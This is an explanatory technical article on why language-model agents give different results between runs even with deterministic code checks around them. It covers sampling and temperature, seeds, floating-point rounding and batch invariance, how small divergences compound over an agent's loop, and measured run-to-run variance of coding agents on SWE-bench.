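# Why language model agents still vary between runs when deterministic checks surround them, and how to measure it

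## Language models, agents and the checks placed around them

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. To generate writing, software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An agent is a larger program built around a language model. It treats some of the model's output as instructions to other software, such as to search a database, open a file or send a message. It executes these instructions and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. Companies use agents to edit code, answer customers, test computer systems for security holes and process office paperwork.

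A model can produce a harmful instruction or an unfounded claim, so developers often use ordinary code to check its output before it takes effect. The code might refuse every action outside an approved list, or discard any claim that comes without a source. Such code always gives the same answer to the same input, which a model usually does not. Adding the code does not, in general, make the whole system predictable. The reasons involve how a model produces text, how an agent turns that text into action, and what the surrounding code compares.

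### From a context to the next token

Models work on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model receives as input: the instructions, the user's request, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. From the context the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

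p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

Here z(i) is the score of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four. A customer has written about a refund, and the four candidate tokens are names of things a support agent could do next. (A real model would split such names into several tokens, which changes nothing in the argument.) The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the formula gives these probabilities at three temperatures:

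| Candidate | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The temperature divides the gaps between the candidates' scores. A low temperature widens the gaps and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring candidate, while a high one spreads it more evenly among the candidates. Temperature does not change the candidates' order.

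A decoding rule then picks one token using these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token, which here is lookup_order. Most models instead use sampling with a temperature, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. To sample at T = 1, the four probabilities are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, and a random number between 0 and 1 selects the token whose stretch it falls in. A draw of 0.41 falls in the first stretch and selects lookup_order, while a draw of 0.70 falls in the second and selects escalate_case.

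The chance that two independent draws agree is the sum of the squared probabilities in a column. At T = 1 that chance is about 47%, so two runs would begin differently more often than not, even though the most probable candidate is three times as likely as the next. At T = 0.5 the chance of agreement rises to about 76%.

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually handles it by picking the most probable token each time, with no random draw. A hosted model can still produce different text from the same prompt, because tiny numerical differences between computations can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

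An algorithm generates the random numbers in a fixed sequence determined by a starting value, called the seed. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, because the same seed and probabilities give the same tokens if the draws are used in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, and gives both the same seed. Sampling stays on, but the two copies should still produce identical text on an ordinary processor with matching software.

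Developers who rent a model over the internet have less control than this suggests. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and a seed, but it marks the seed as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". An older, undated page of Anthropic's documentation similarly warns that even a temperature of 0.0 will not make its models' results fully deterministic. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 may still include a temperature, but it has no effect. Sometimes the software between the developer and the model also hides the controls. For *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, a study of a security-testing agent, the independent researcher Moutesidis (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 through a host program that exposed neither a temperature nor a seed.

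Whichever rule picks a token, the model adds it to the context and uses that longer context to compute all later scores. A different token early on therefore changes the probabilities of every token after it. Even a continuation of twenty tokens has roughly 10^94 possible versions with a vocabulary of 50,000, by Hydari and Iqbal's count.

### The agent loop

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any software that the agent can call, such as a search function or a payment system. *Building effective agents*, an engineering post that Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes agents, where the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, where code written in advance fixes the order of the steps.

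One invented example is an agent that reviews supplier invoices for a company's accounts department. Each invoice has a file containing the invoice, the purchase order and any correspondence. The agent must finish by recommending whether to pay, query (ask someone for clarification) or reject the invoice, and must quote a line from the file in support.

The first context holds the instructions, a description of the available tools and the invoice number. The model generates text from this context, and the agent's software parses the text and finds a request to open the invoice. The software opens the invoice and adds its contents to the context. The model then generates more text from the longer context, perhaps a request to fetch the purchase order, and the software fetches that too. After some rounds, the output contains a recommendation instead of a request, and the loop stops. A run is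 one complete execution of this loop, on one task from a fixed starting state. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of every model output, tool call and tool result, including the final answer.

Because an agent acts on the model's output in a loop, a small difference in text can change what the agent does, whereas in a conversation it often changes only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent whose output names the tool to call, where a few different tokens turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human. They also show two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and one for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The texts are nearly the same, but the second query can return many more customers, and the agent bases its next steps on the result.

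### Checks in ordinary code

An action or claim that the model puts forward is a proposal until something accepts it. Moutesidis describes this kind of agent as "a proposal generator" whose proposal may be excellent or worthless, and the same prompt can produce either on consecutive runs. A deterministic check is code that a proposal must pass before it is accepted, and that always returns the same verdict for the same proposal and recorded state. The definition includes recorded state because most checks compare the proposal with something else, such as a list or a file. If someone edits the list, the verdict may change, but the check is still deterministic.

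A scope check tests whether an action falls within an authorised set of targets, tools or operations. For the invoice agent, the code looks up the invoice number in the batch that the accounts department assigned and stops if the number isn't there. In Moutesidis's study, such a check runs before each of the security agent's outgoing actions. Limits stated only once in the prompt may no longer have an effect a hundred steps later. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes an equivalent check for a coding agent that adds validation of bank account numbers to a payment program. One of the conditions is that every changed file lies inside the payments folder.

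Under an evidence requirement, code accepts a claim only if the claim cites an artifact that the code can match against the record. The invoice agent must quote a line from the file, and the code searches the file for that exact string. If the agent has misquoted the line or made it up, the search fails and the code rejects the recommendation. A match shows that the citation is genuine, but not that the conclusion is true, as Moutesidis notes for the security agent.

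A schema check tests the form of an output against a schema, which lists the fields the output must have and the values each may take. For instance, the recommendation field might have to hold "pay", "query" or "reject". Code can check the finished output and reject it if it does not fit the schema, or it can enforce the schema while the model is generating. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists enforcement during generation among the ways of choosing a token. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break the required format, and the next token is chosen from the rest. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer output that conforms to a schema.

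The schema still doesn't determine which of the three recommendations appears, since all three are valid values. A valid format for tool calls also doesn't ensure that the model makes one. OpenAI's interface lets a developer require a call to a particular tool, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model returns an error if a developer tries this. With that model, a developer can guarantee the format of a call, but whether the model makes one depends on what it generates.

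Some systems add a model verifier, a second language model that judges the first one's proposal. It may well catch errors that no string comparison could, but it can return different verdicts on the same proposal, so it is not a deterministic check. Systems often use both kinds of check. In *VReAct*, a design for agents with built-in verification, Afoud and Wu (2026) separate the deterministic gate from an optional model judge so that they can measure what each contributes and costs.

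### What the word "deterministic" describes

People who call an agent "deterministic" may mean that the model always produces the same text from the same context. They may instead mean that the check always accepts or always refuses the same proposal when it is compared with the same record, or that the whole system always reaches the same recommendation for the same invoice.

An agent's results can vary a good deal between runs even when the check on its output is deterministic. Suppose the invoice agent quotes a line correctly on Monday but drops a word from it on Tuesday. The code applies the same check on both days, but it accepts Monday's proposal and rejects Tuesday's because the proposals differ.

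Even if the model's output were deterministic, the system's result could still vary, because a tool may return something new. For example, if an email arrives in the file overnight, the second run starts from a different context. A system can also give a stable result when the model's output varies. Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs of their coding agent. The first and third produce differently structured code that passes the same tests and changes nothing else that matters for approval. The second uses an outside software library that is not on the approved list, and the check rejects it. They treat the first and third results as equivalent because they agree on every process-relevant property, meaning every feature that later steps or people use. The invoice agent's recommendation is clearly such a property, but the wording of its explanation probably isn't, unless someone in accounts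 acts on it.

Their proposal is conceptual, without an experiment behind it, but it is clear about what has to stay fixed. The processing may vary. The relevant properties and the conditions for acceptance must be settled before the run starts, and the agent must have no way to alter them. Nothing in this requires the conditions to single out one result. Several different results may satisfy them, and Mandl and colleagues call this "a robustness question rather than a failure of the controlled transition". (They also allow human approval among the conditions, and a human reviewer, like a model verifier, may judge the same proposal differently on another day.)

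### Two runs on one invoice

Suppose an invoice in the assigned batch contains the line "Additional hours as agreed, 6 at 90.00". The purchase order covers forty hours and does not mention extra ones. In an email, the buyer thanks the supplier for staying late.

In one run, the agent quotes the line about additional hours, treats the email as confirmation that the buyer wanted them, and recommends pay. In a second run, with the same file and instructions, it quotes the same line, points out that nobody approved the hours in writing, and recommends query.

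The code finds the invoice number in the batch and the exact quoted line in the file both times. Neither check has a bug, and rerunning them on either proposal would give the same verdict. Yet the supplier gets paid in one case and receives a letter with questions in the other.

Similar variation also occurs in real use. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of agents for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), mentions two customers who each independently reran the same scan on unchanged code with the same model version and got a different number of findings. The survey attributes the difference to ordinary sampling. These are customer reports, not an experiment, so they don't show how often this happens.

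## Why the same model call can give different outputs

A model call sends one context to a model and gets one output back. Identical calls can give different outputs for two reasons. First, developers often have the decoding rule pick tokens at random because they want varied text. Second, the scores used to compute token probabilities may unintentionally differ slightly between calls. Setting the temperature to zero stops the random picks but doesn't prevent the differences in scores.

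### Two nearly tied tokens

Suppose the invoice agent's model is about to generate its recommendation, and only two tokens have a real chance: "pay", with a score of 12.0625, and "query", with a score of 12. With two candidates, the softmax formula reduces to

p(pay) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(z(pay) − z(query))/T)]

so the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, divided by the temperature. The table gives the results for these scores, and for the case where the two scores trade places.

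| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pay" leads by 0.0625 | pay 51.6%, query 48.4% | pay 53.1%, query 46.9% | pay every time |
| "query" leads by 0.0625 | pay 48.4%, query 51.6% | pay 46.9%, query 53.1% | query every time |

At temperature T = 1, two calls give different recommendations about half the time, and at T = 0.5 they differ only slightly less often. At T = 0, the model always picks the option with the higher score, however small the difference, so every call recommends paying as long as the scores stay the same.

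If the two scores swap, the probabilities at T = 1 shift by about three percentage points, which would take thousands of calls to detect. At T = 0, the recommendation changes from always "pay" to always "query". A temperature of zero gives stable results when one token is clearly ahead, but when the top tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical error can change the answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

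Servers commonly run models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125. Around 12, the numbers it can represent are 0.0625 apart, so there are none between the two scores in the example. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the processor rounds it to the nearer one.

Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives about 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125 because that is nearer than 1. If the processor instead starts by adding 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again.

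Longer sums have more possible results when the order of addition changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals. A language model computes its scores from an enormous number of sums, many with thousands of terms.

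### Why the order changes between calls

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once on separate cores. Some GPU programs add numbers in the order the cores finish, which is unpredictable, but according to a Thinking Machines Lab post, computing a model's scores normally involves none of these programs. The post quotes and disputes Yuan and colleagues, who give the popular explanation that this unpredictable order makes the scores vary. Its evidence is a short test that multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result matches the first to the last bit, even though the GPU rounds numbers and uses many cores.

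He argues that the batch size is what changes. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and requests join it as they arrive and leave as they finish. Most kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying matrices, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum a + b + c + d on a GPU with two cores. When a request runs alone, the kernel avoids leaving a core idle by computing a + b on one core and c + d on the other, then adding the two results. With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, and a core adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The kernel is deterministic in both cases because the same batch size always leads to the same order.

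Users cannot predict the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The number of other requests changes the rounding, though their text does not enter the calculation. Ordinary kernels therefore lack batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the server program SGLang, gives the same explanation and calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism.

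An independent experiment supports He's account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, made 32,640 next-token predictions with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They processed each text alone twice, then in a batch of 32. The most likely next token never changed between the two solo passes, but it changed 62 times in the batch. If the cores' finishing order were the cause, the solo passes should have differed too. On an Apple processor, the same operation gave identical results with and without batching, so rounding alone doesn't make the effect inevitable, and it depends on how programmers write the kernels.

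### How rounding changes the text

At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the output only where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. All 62 of those changes happened where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only about 4% of the predictions. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that diverge at such a point. In one, the probabilities are 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other, produced under different hardware or batch settings, they are 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have".

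In the main experiment in his post, He sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 992 must have split again later, since no complete answer appeared more than 78 times. The experiment used one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about other calls.

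Once two outputs differ in one token, they soon differ in later tokens too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 answers of 512 tokens twice with Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. In most answers, a second difference followed almost immediately.

A change that is rare for each token can still affect most answers. In another of their tests, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of the small Qwen model answer 256 school maths questions. Batching changed the top token at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps (about 0.65%), an average of 0.77 changes per answer. If the changes were spread at random, about 54% of the answers would contain at least one, and the measured share was 53.8%. These answers averaged 119 tokens, and an agent's run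 can be far longer.

Rounding also affects sampling, though less visibly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step, across 50 repeats for four models on four kinds of processor. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, even though the underlying scores varied by similar amounts at all probability levels.

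The softmax formula explains this pattern. If a token's score changes by a small d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, a change of 0.1 in the score moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Rounding therefore matters little in a text where almost every token has a probability close to 1.

### Number formats and hardware

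Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect benchmark scores. They tested four models at temperature zero on five sets of maths and programming problems. They ran each test in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They did this in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16) and the 32-bit FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the problem sets.

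| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The figure of 9.2 is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The two DeepSeek models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which creates more chances for near-ties. In BF16, the length of their AIME'24 outputs had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens across configurations.

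On MATH500, the first model's text differed between configurations for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point, so many of the different texts must have led to equally good answers. All four models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest rounding differences were 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2³ and 2¹³, as expected from the formats' 7, 10 and 23 fraction bits. Over 32,640 predictions, batching changed the top token 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

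The effect of batch size is much less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batch sizes from 2 to 64. The three teams used different models, software and comparisons, so their results don't establish that small batches reduce variation.

Testing only one text length can also make a setup look deterministic when it isn't. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no rounding differences with texts of 512 tokens at the batch sizes they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, however, more than half of the steps showed a rounding difference at batch sizes of 8 and 16.

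### What a seed does and does not fix

A seed fixes the random numbers but not the scores. In the two-token example at T = 1, "pay" covers the range from 0 to 0.516, or from 0 to 0.484 if the two scores are swapped. A random number of 0.3 selects "pay" either way, but 0.5 selects "pay" in one case and "query" in the other. With a fixed seed, the swap changes the token only if the random number falls between 0.484 and 0.516, which happens about 3% of the time, whereas at temperature zero it always changes the token. But seeded sampling can also vary when no tokens are nearly tied, because the random number can fall near the boundary between two ranges, where a small change in the scores changes the token.

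*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses seeds to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. A checker takes the company's output and recomputes each token from the text before it, with the same seed. More than 98% of the tokens match. This is enough to detect a cheaper, compressed version of the model within 300 tokens, but it does not guarantee an exact repeat. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, 100 tokens in a row would all match only 13% of the time.

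The software must also give each request the same random numbers every time. If it assigns them by position in the batch, a request that moves to another position can receive different numbers even with the same seed. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by tying the random sequence to the request itself.

Confusing variation from random sampling with variation from limited numerical precision can distort an experiment. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, compared average accuracy across six configurations, and attributed the variation largely to limited precision. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, with 16 attempts per problem, the standard deviation was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 attempts, it was higher in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37), even though FP32 had been almost perfectly repeatable at temperature zero. Random sampling probably accounts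 for much of this variation, particularly with only 30 problems.

### Ways to make the scores repeat

Using FP32 throughout is the simplest remedy, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the model's learned numbers in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. Up to 3.4% of outputs still diverged in their tests, so higher precision makes divergence rare but doesn't eliminate it.

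Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's answers about Feynman were identical. In He's speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

Later measurements found a larger slowdown. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable output. Switching to batch-invariant kernels slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues report that a server can lose up to 74% of its throughput. Both teams are proposing alternatives to these kernels, so they have some interest in showing how slow the kernels are, but all three sets of measurements show a large slowdown.

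LLM-42, the alternative from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them by recomputing recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so this second calculation is repeatable. If a token does not match, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last matching token. Users receive only tokens that have passed the check. More than half of the requests need no rollback, and requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check.

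CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, also relies on keeping the shape the same, but fixes it in advance. It processes each prompt separately, and during generation it pads every batch with dummy entries up to a set size, which was 256 in most experiments. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. However, padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded size went above 64.

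The team proves that CoRun's output does not depend on the other requests, provided that the kernels behave as described and the hardware and software stay the same. They also tested three models, and for each one, 32 prompts gave identical results alone and in a batch of 32. But the outputs were at most eight tokens long, while He's answers about Feynman only began to differ at the 103rd token. A test this short could easily miss a fault, so the case for CoRun rests mainly on the proof.

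Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead try to change the model so that it produces fewer near-ties. During fine-tuning, a further round of training, they add a penalty of max(0, m − g) to the usual training objective, where g is the gap between the top two scores and m is the minimum gap they want. They set m at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding differences. The penalty is zero when g is at least m.

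On the maths questions, 38.1% of answers changed under batching, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was also lower, at 33.1% compared with 35.9%. The remaining changes happened at about the same gaps as before, because training doesn't change the rounding. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, and the experiments covered only models with about half a billion parameters or fewer. This kind of fine-tuning may reduce how often a slower check is needed, but it cannot make a model call deterministic.

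### What must stay the same for one call to repeat

People who run an open model on their own machines can, with effort, control everything that affects the output, but customers of a hosted model can't, because the provider chooses the hardware, kernels and batches. Customers are also losing settings such as seed, which OpenAI has deprecated, and temperature, which OpenRouter reports has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

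An open model can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open model. On rough statistics of how the model called tools, some of these services were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version.

An exact repeat is guaranteed only if all of the following stay the same:

- **The input tokens.** These include the system's instructions, the tool descriptions and anything that software inserts automatically, such as today's date.
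- **The model.** Its learned numbers must be identical, and so must the number format for storing them and calculating with them.
- **The decoding settings.** Besides the temperature, these include any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, any schema that restricts the output, and the maximum length.
- **The random numbers.** If the call uses sampling, it needs the same seed and software that assigns the same random numbers to the request.
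- **The hardware.** Both the type and the number of processors matter, as does the way the model is split across them.
- **The software.** A new version of the server program, the kernels or the drivers can change the arithmetic.
- **The order of addition.** The system needs batch-invariant kernels or some other way to keep the order fixed. The order must also not depend on whether the server reads a prompt in one piece, reads it in several, or reuses stored results from an earlier call.
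- **The routing inside the model.** Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts. If those parts have limited capacity, other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token goes through.

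## How small differences grow over an agent's run

A small difference in a model's output can grow with each round of an agent's loop. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a state that software repeatedly updates, and their notation helps locate where two runs can diverge.

### One round of the loop

Before round r, the state is everything the system has available:

S(r) = [G, C(r), M(r), Tools(r), E(r)]

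G is the user's goal, C(r) is the conversation so far, and M(r) is memory and retrieved documents. Tools(r) is the set of tools on offer. E(r) is the environment, which includes files, databases, web pages, the clock and other people. A round then goes as follows:

1. The software builds a context from the state. Much of the state stays outside the context until a tool fetches it.
2. The model and the decoding rule produce an output, Y(r), from the context.
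3. The software parses the output into an action: A(r) = Parse(Y(r)).
4. A tool carries out the action and returns an observation. The observation depends on the environment at that moment as well as on the action: O(r) = Respond(A(r), E(r)).
5. The software adds all of this to the state: S(r+1) = Update(S(r), Y(r), A(r), O(r)).

Suppose the invoice agent's first output requests the purchase order in one run and the email thread in another. The two outputs differ by a few tokens, but the contexts in the second round differ by a whole document, and every later output depends on those contexts.

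### Variation from outside the model

Fixing the model, the context, the arithmetic and the random numbers makes step 2 repeatable, but the other steps can still vary, most obviously when they use live data. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) compares two tests of agents that search for information. In BrowseComp, agents search the live web, so their results depend on the search service and on what is online that day. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection of documents. A third test, BFCL V4, standardises the search and page-fetching tools but not the pages they return, so its results can still vary. Many websites also vary on purpose. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper, lists A/B tests (which show different versions of a page to different visitors), personalisation and limits on how fast visitors can send requests.

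Data can also change in the middle of a run. *EnvOS* (2026) builds tests in which a record changes after an agent reads a value from it. In one, a clinic session moves to another location, and in the other, the limit on an insurance policy changes before the agent calculates how much to approve. Outside a test, a fast run could easily read such a record before the change and a slow run after it.

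Timing also matters when a run has a time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. Of the runs that hit the limit, 11.8% still passed because they had already done enough. The analysis leaves out roughly 27% of all runs because of infrastructure failures, such as a crashed sandbox or an interruption at the model's provider.

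Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 in six configurations. According to ZenML's summary of that work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous configurations. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they had not solved before.

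Retries add variation too, because a network delay can change what the model receives. If a request for the purchase order times out, the software might retry silently, or it might add an error message to the context and call the model again.

Differences in what an agent remembers can make its runs diverge. An agent that saves notes from Monday's run starts Tuesday's run from a different state. Within a run, the context has a maximum length, and software may drop the oldest material to make room. *Agentic Security* gives the example of a 200,000-token context in which fixed instructions take up 12,000 tokens. If each phase of a security scan adds 28,000 tokens, the context fills up during the seventh phase. A run with longer tool results loses its early evidence sooner, so two runs may reach the reporting stage with different parts of the record missing.

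### The chance that two runs match throughout

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. As with single tokens, the chance that two independent runs match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905

or 90.5%. If a run contains thirty such decisions, the chance that two runs match at every one is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. More than half of all pairs have separated by the seventh decision.

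| Probability of the favoured action | Match at 1 decision | At all of 10 | At all of 30 | At all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 2% | 0.001% | practically 0 |

Multiplying in this way requires three conditions. The runs must make their random draws independently, which two runs with the same seed would not. The same action must bring back the same observation in both runs, because otherwise they can separate without any difference in the model's choices. Finally, the chance of matching at a later decision must not depend on which earlier action both runs took. Where it does depend on that, the calculation has to follow each branch separately:

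M(s) = p(1)²M(s1) + p(2)²M(s2) + …

Here M(s) is the chance that two runs now in state s match from there to the end, p(1) is the probability of the first action, and s1 is the state that action leads to. M equals 1 once the run is over. The decisions within a run need not be independent, since each probability is conditional on the shared history.

The answer also depends on what counts as a decision. If every token counts, and the most likely token has a 99.9% probability at each step, two runs of 1,000 tokens have only a 14% chance of matching exactly. Many of the mismatches would be harmless changes of wording, so for most purposes it makes more sense to count choices between actions.

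*Agentic Security* uses a related formula to explain why customers got different numbers of findings from scans of unchanged code. If a run contains L sampled decisions, and κ is the chance that two runs match on the most repeatable one, the chance that they match on all of them is at most κ^L. When all the decisions are equally repeatable, this bound equals the product above. Otherwise it can be far above the actual chance. For twenty decisions split 99/1 and ten split 50/50, the bound is 55%, but the actual chance is about 0.07%.

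The survey concludes that taking decisions away from the model does far more than lowering the temperature, but the formula alone doesn't establish this. Halving the number of 95/5 decisions from thirty to fifteen raises the chance that two runs match fully from 5% to 22%. If each decision depends on a single token, keeping all thirty and halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the odds to about 99.7/0.3 and raises the chance to 85%. The survey's advice is better suited to close decisions. For a single 55/45 decision, halving the temperature raises the chance of a match only from 50.5% to 52%, while removing the decision raises it to 100%.

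### Ten runs of each coding agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. An agent edits the code to fix a problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger open model accessed through its developer's hosted service. They combined each model with two scaffolds, the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools. These were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at zero. Running all 500 tasks ten times in each of these twelve set-ups produced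 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Scaffold | Solved at that temperature | Solved at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
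| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. For instance, DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its recommended temperature.

These gaps look modest because each score averages 500 tasks, so good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another. Results on individual tasks vary much more. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, which means it solved 37.4% of tasks in some attempts but not in others.

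The agent also solves some tasks more reliably than others. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would solve only about 0.5% of them five times in a row, rather than 15.5%.

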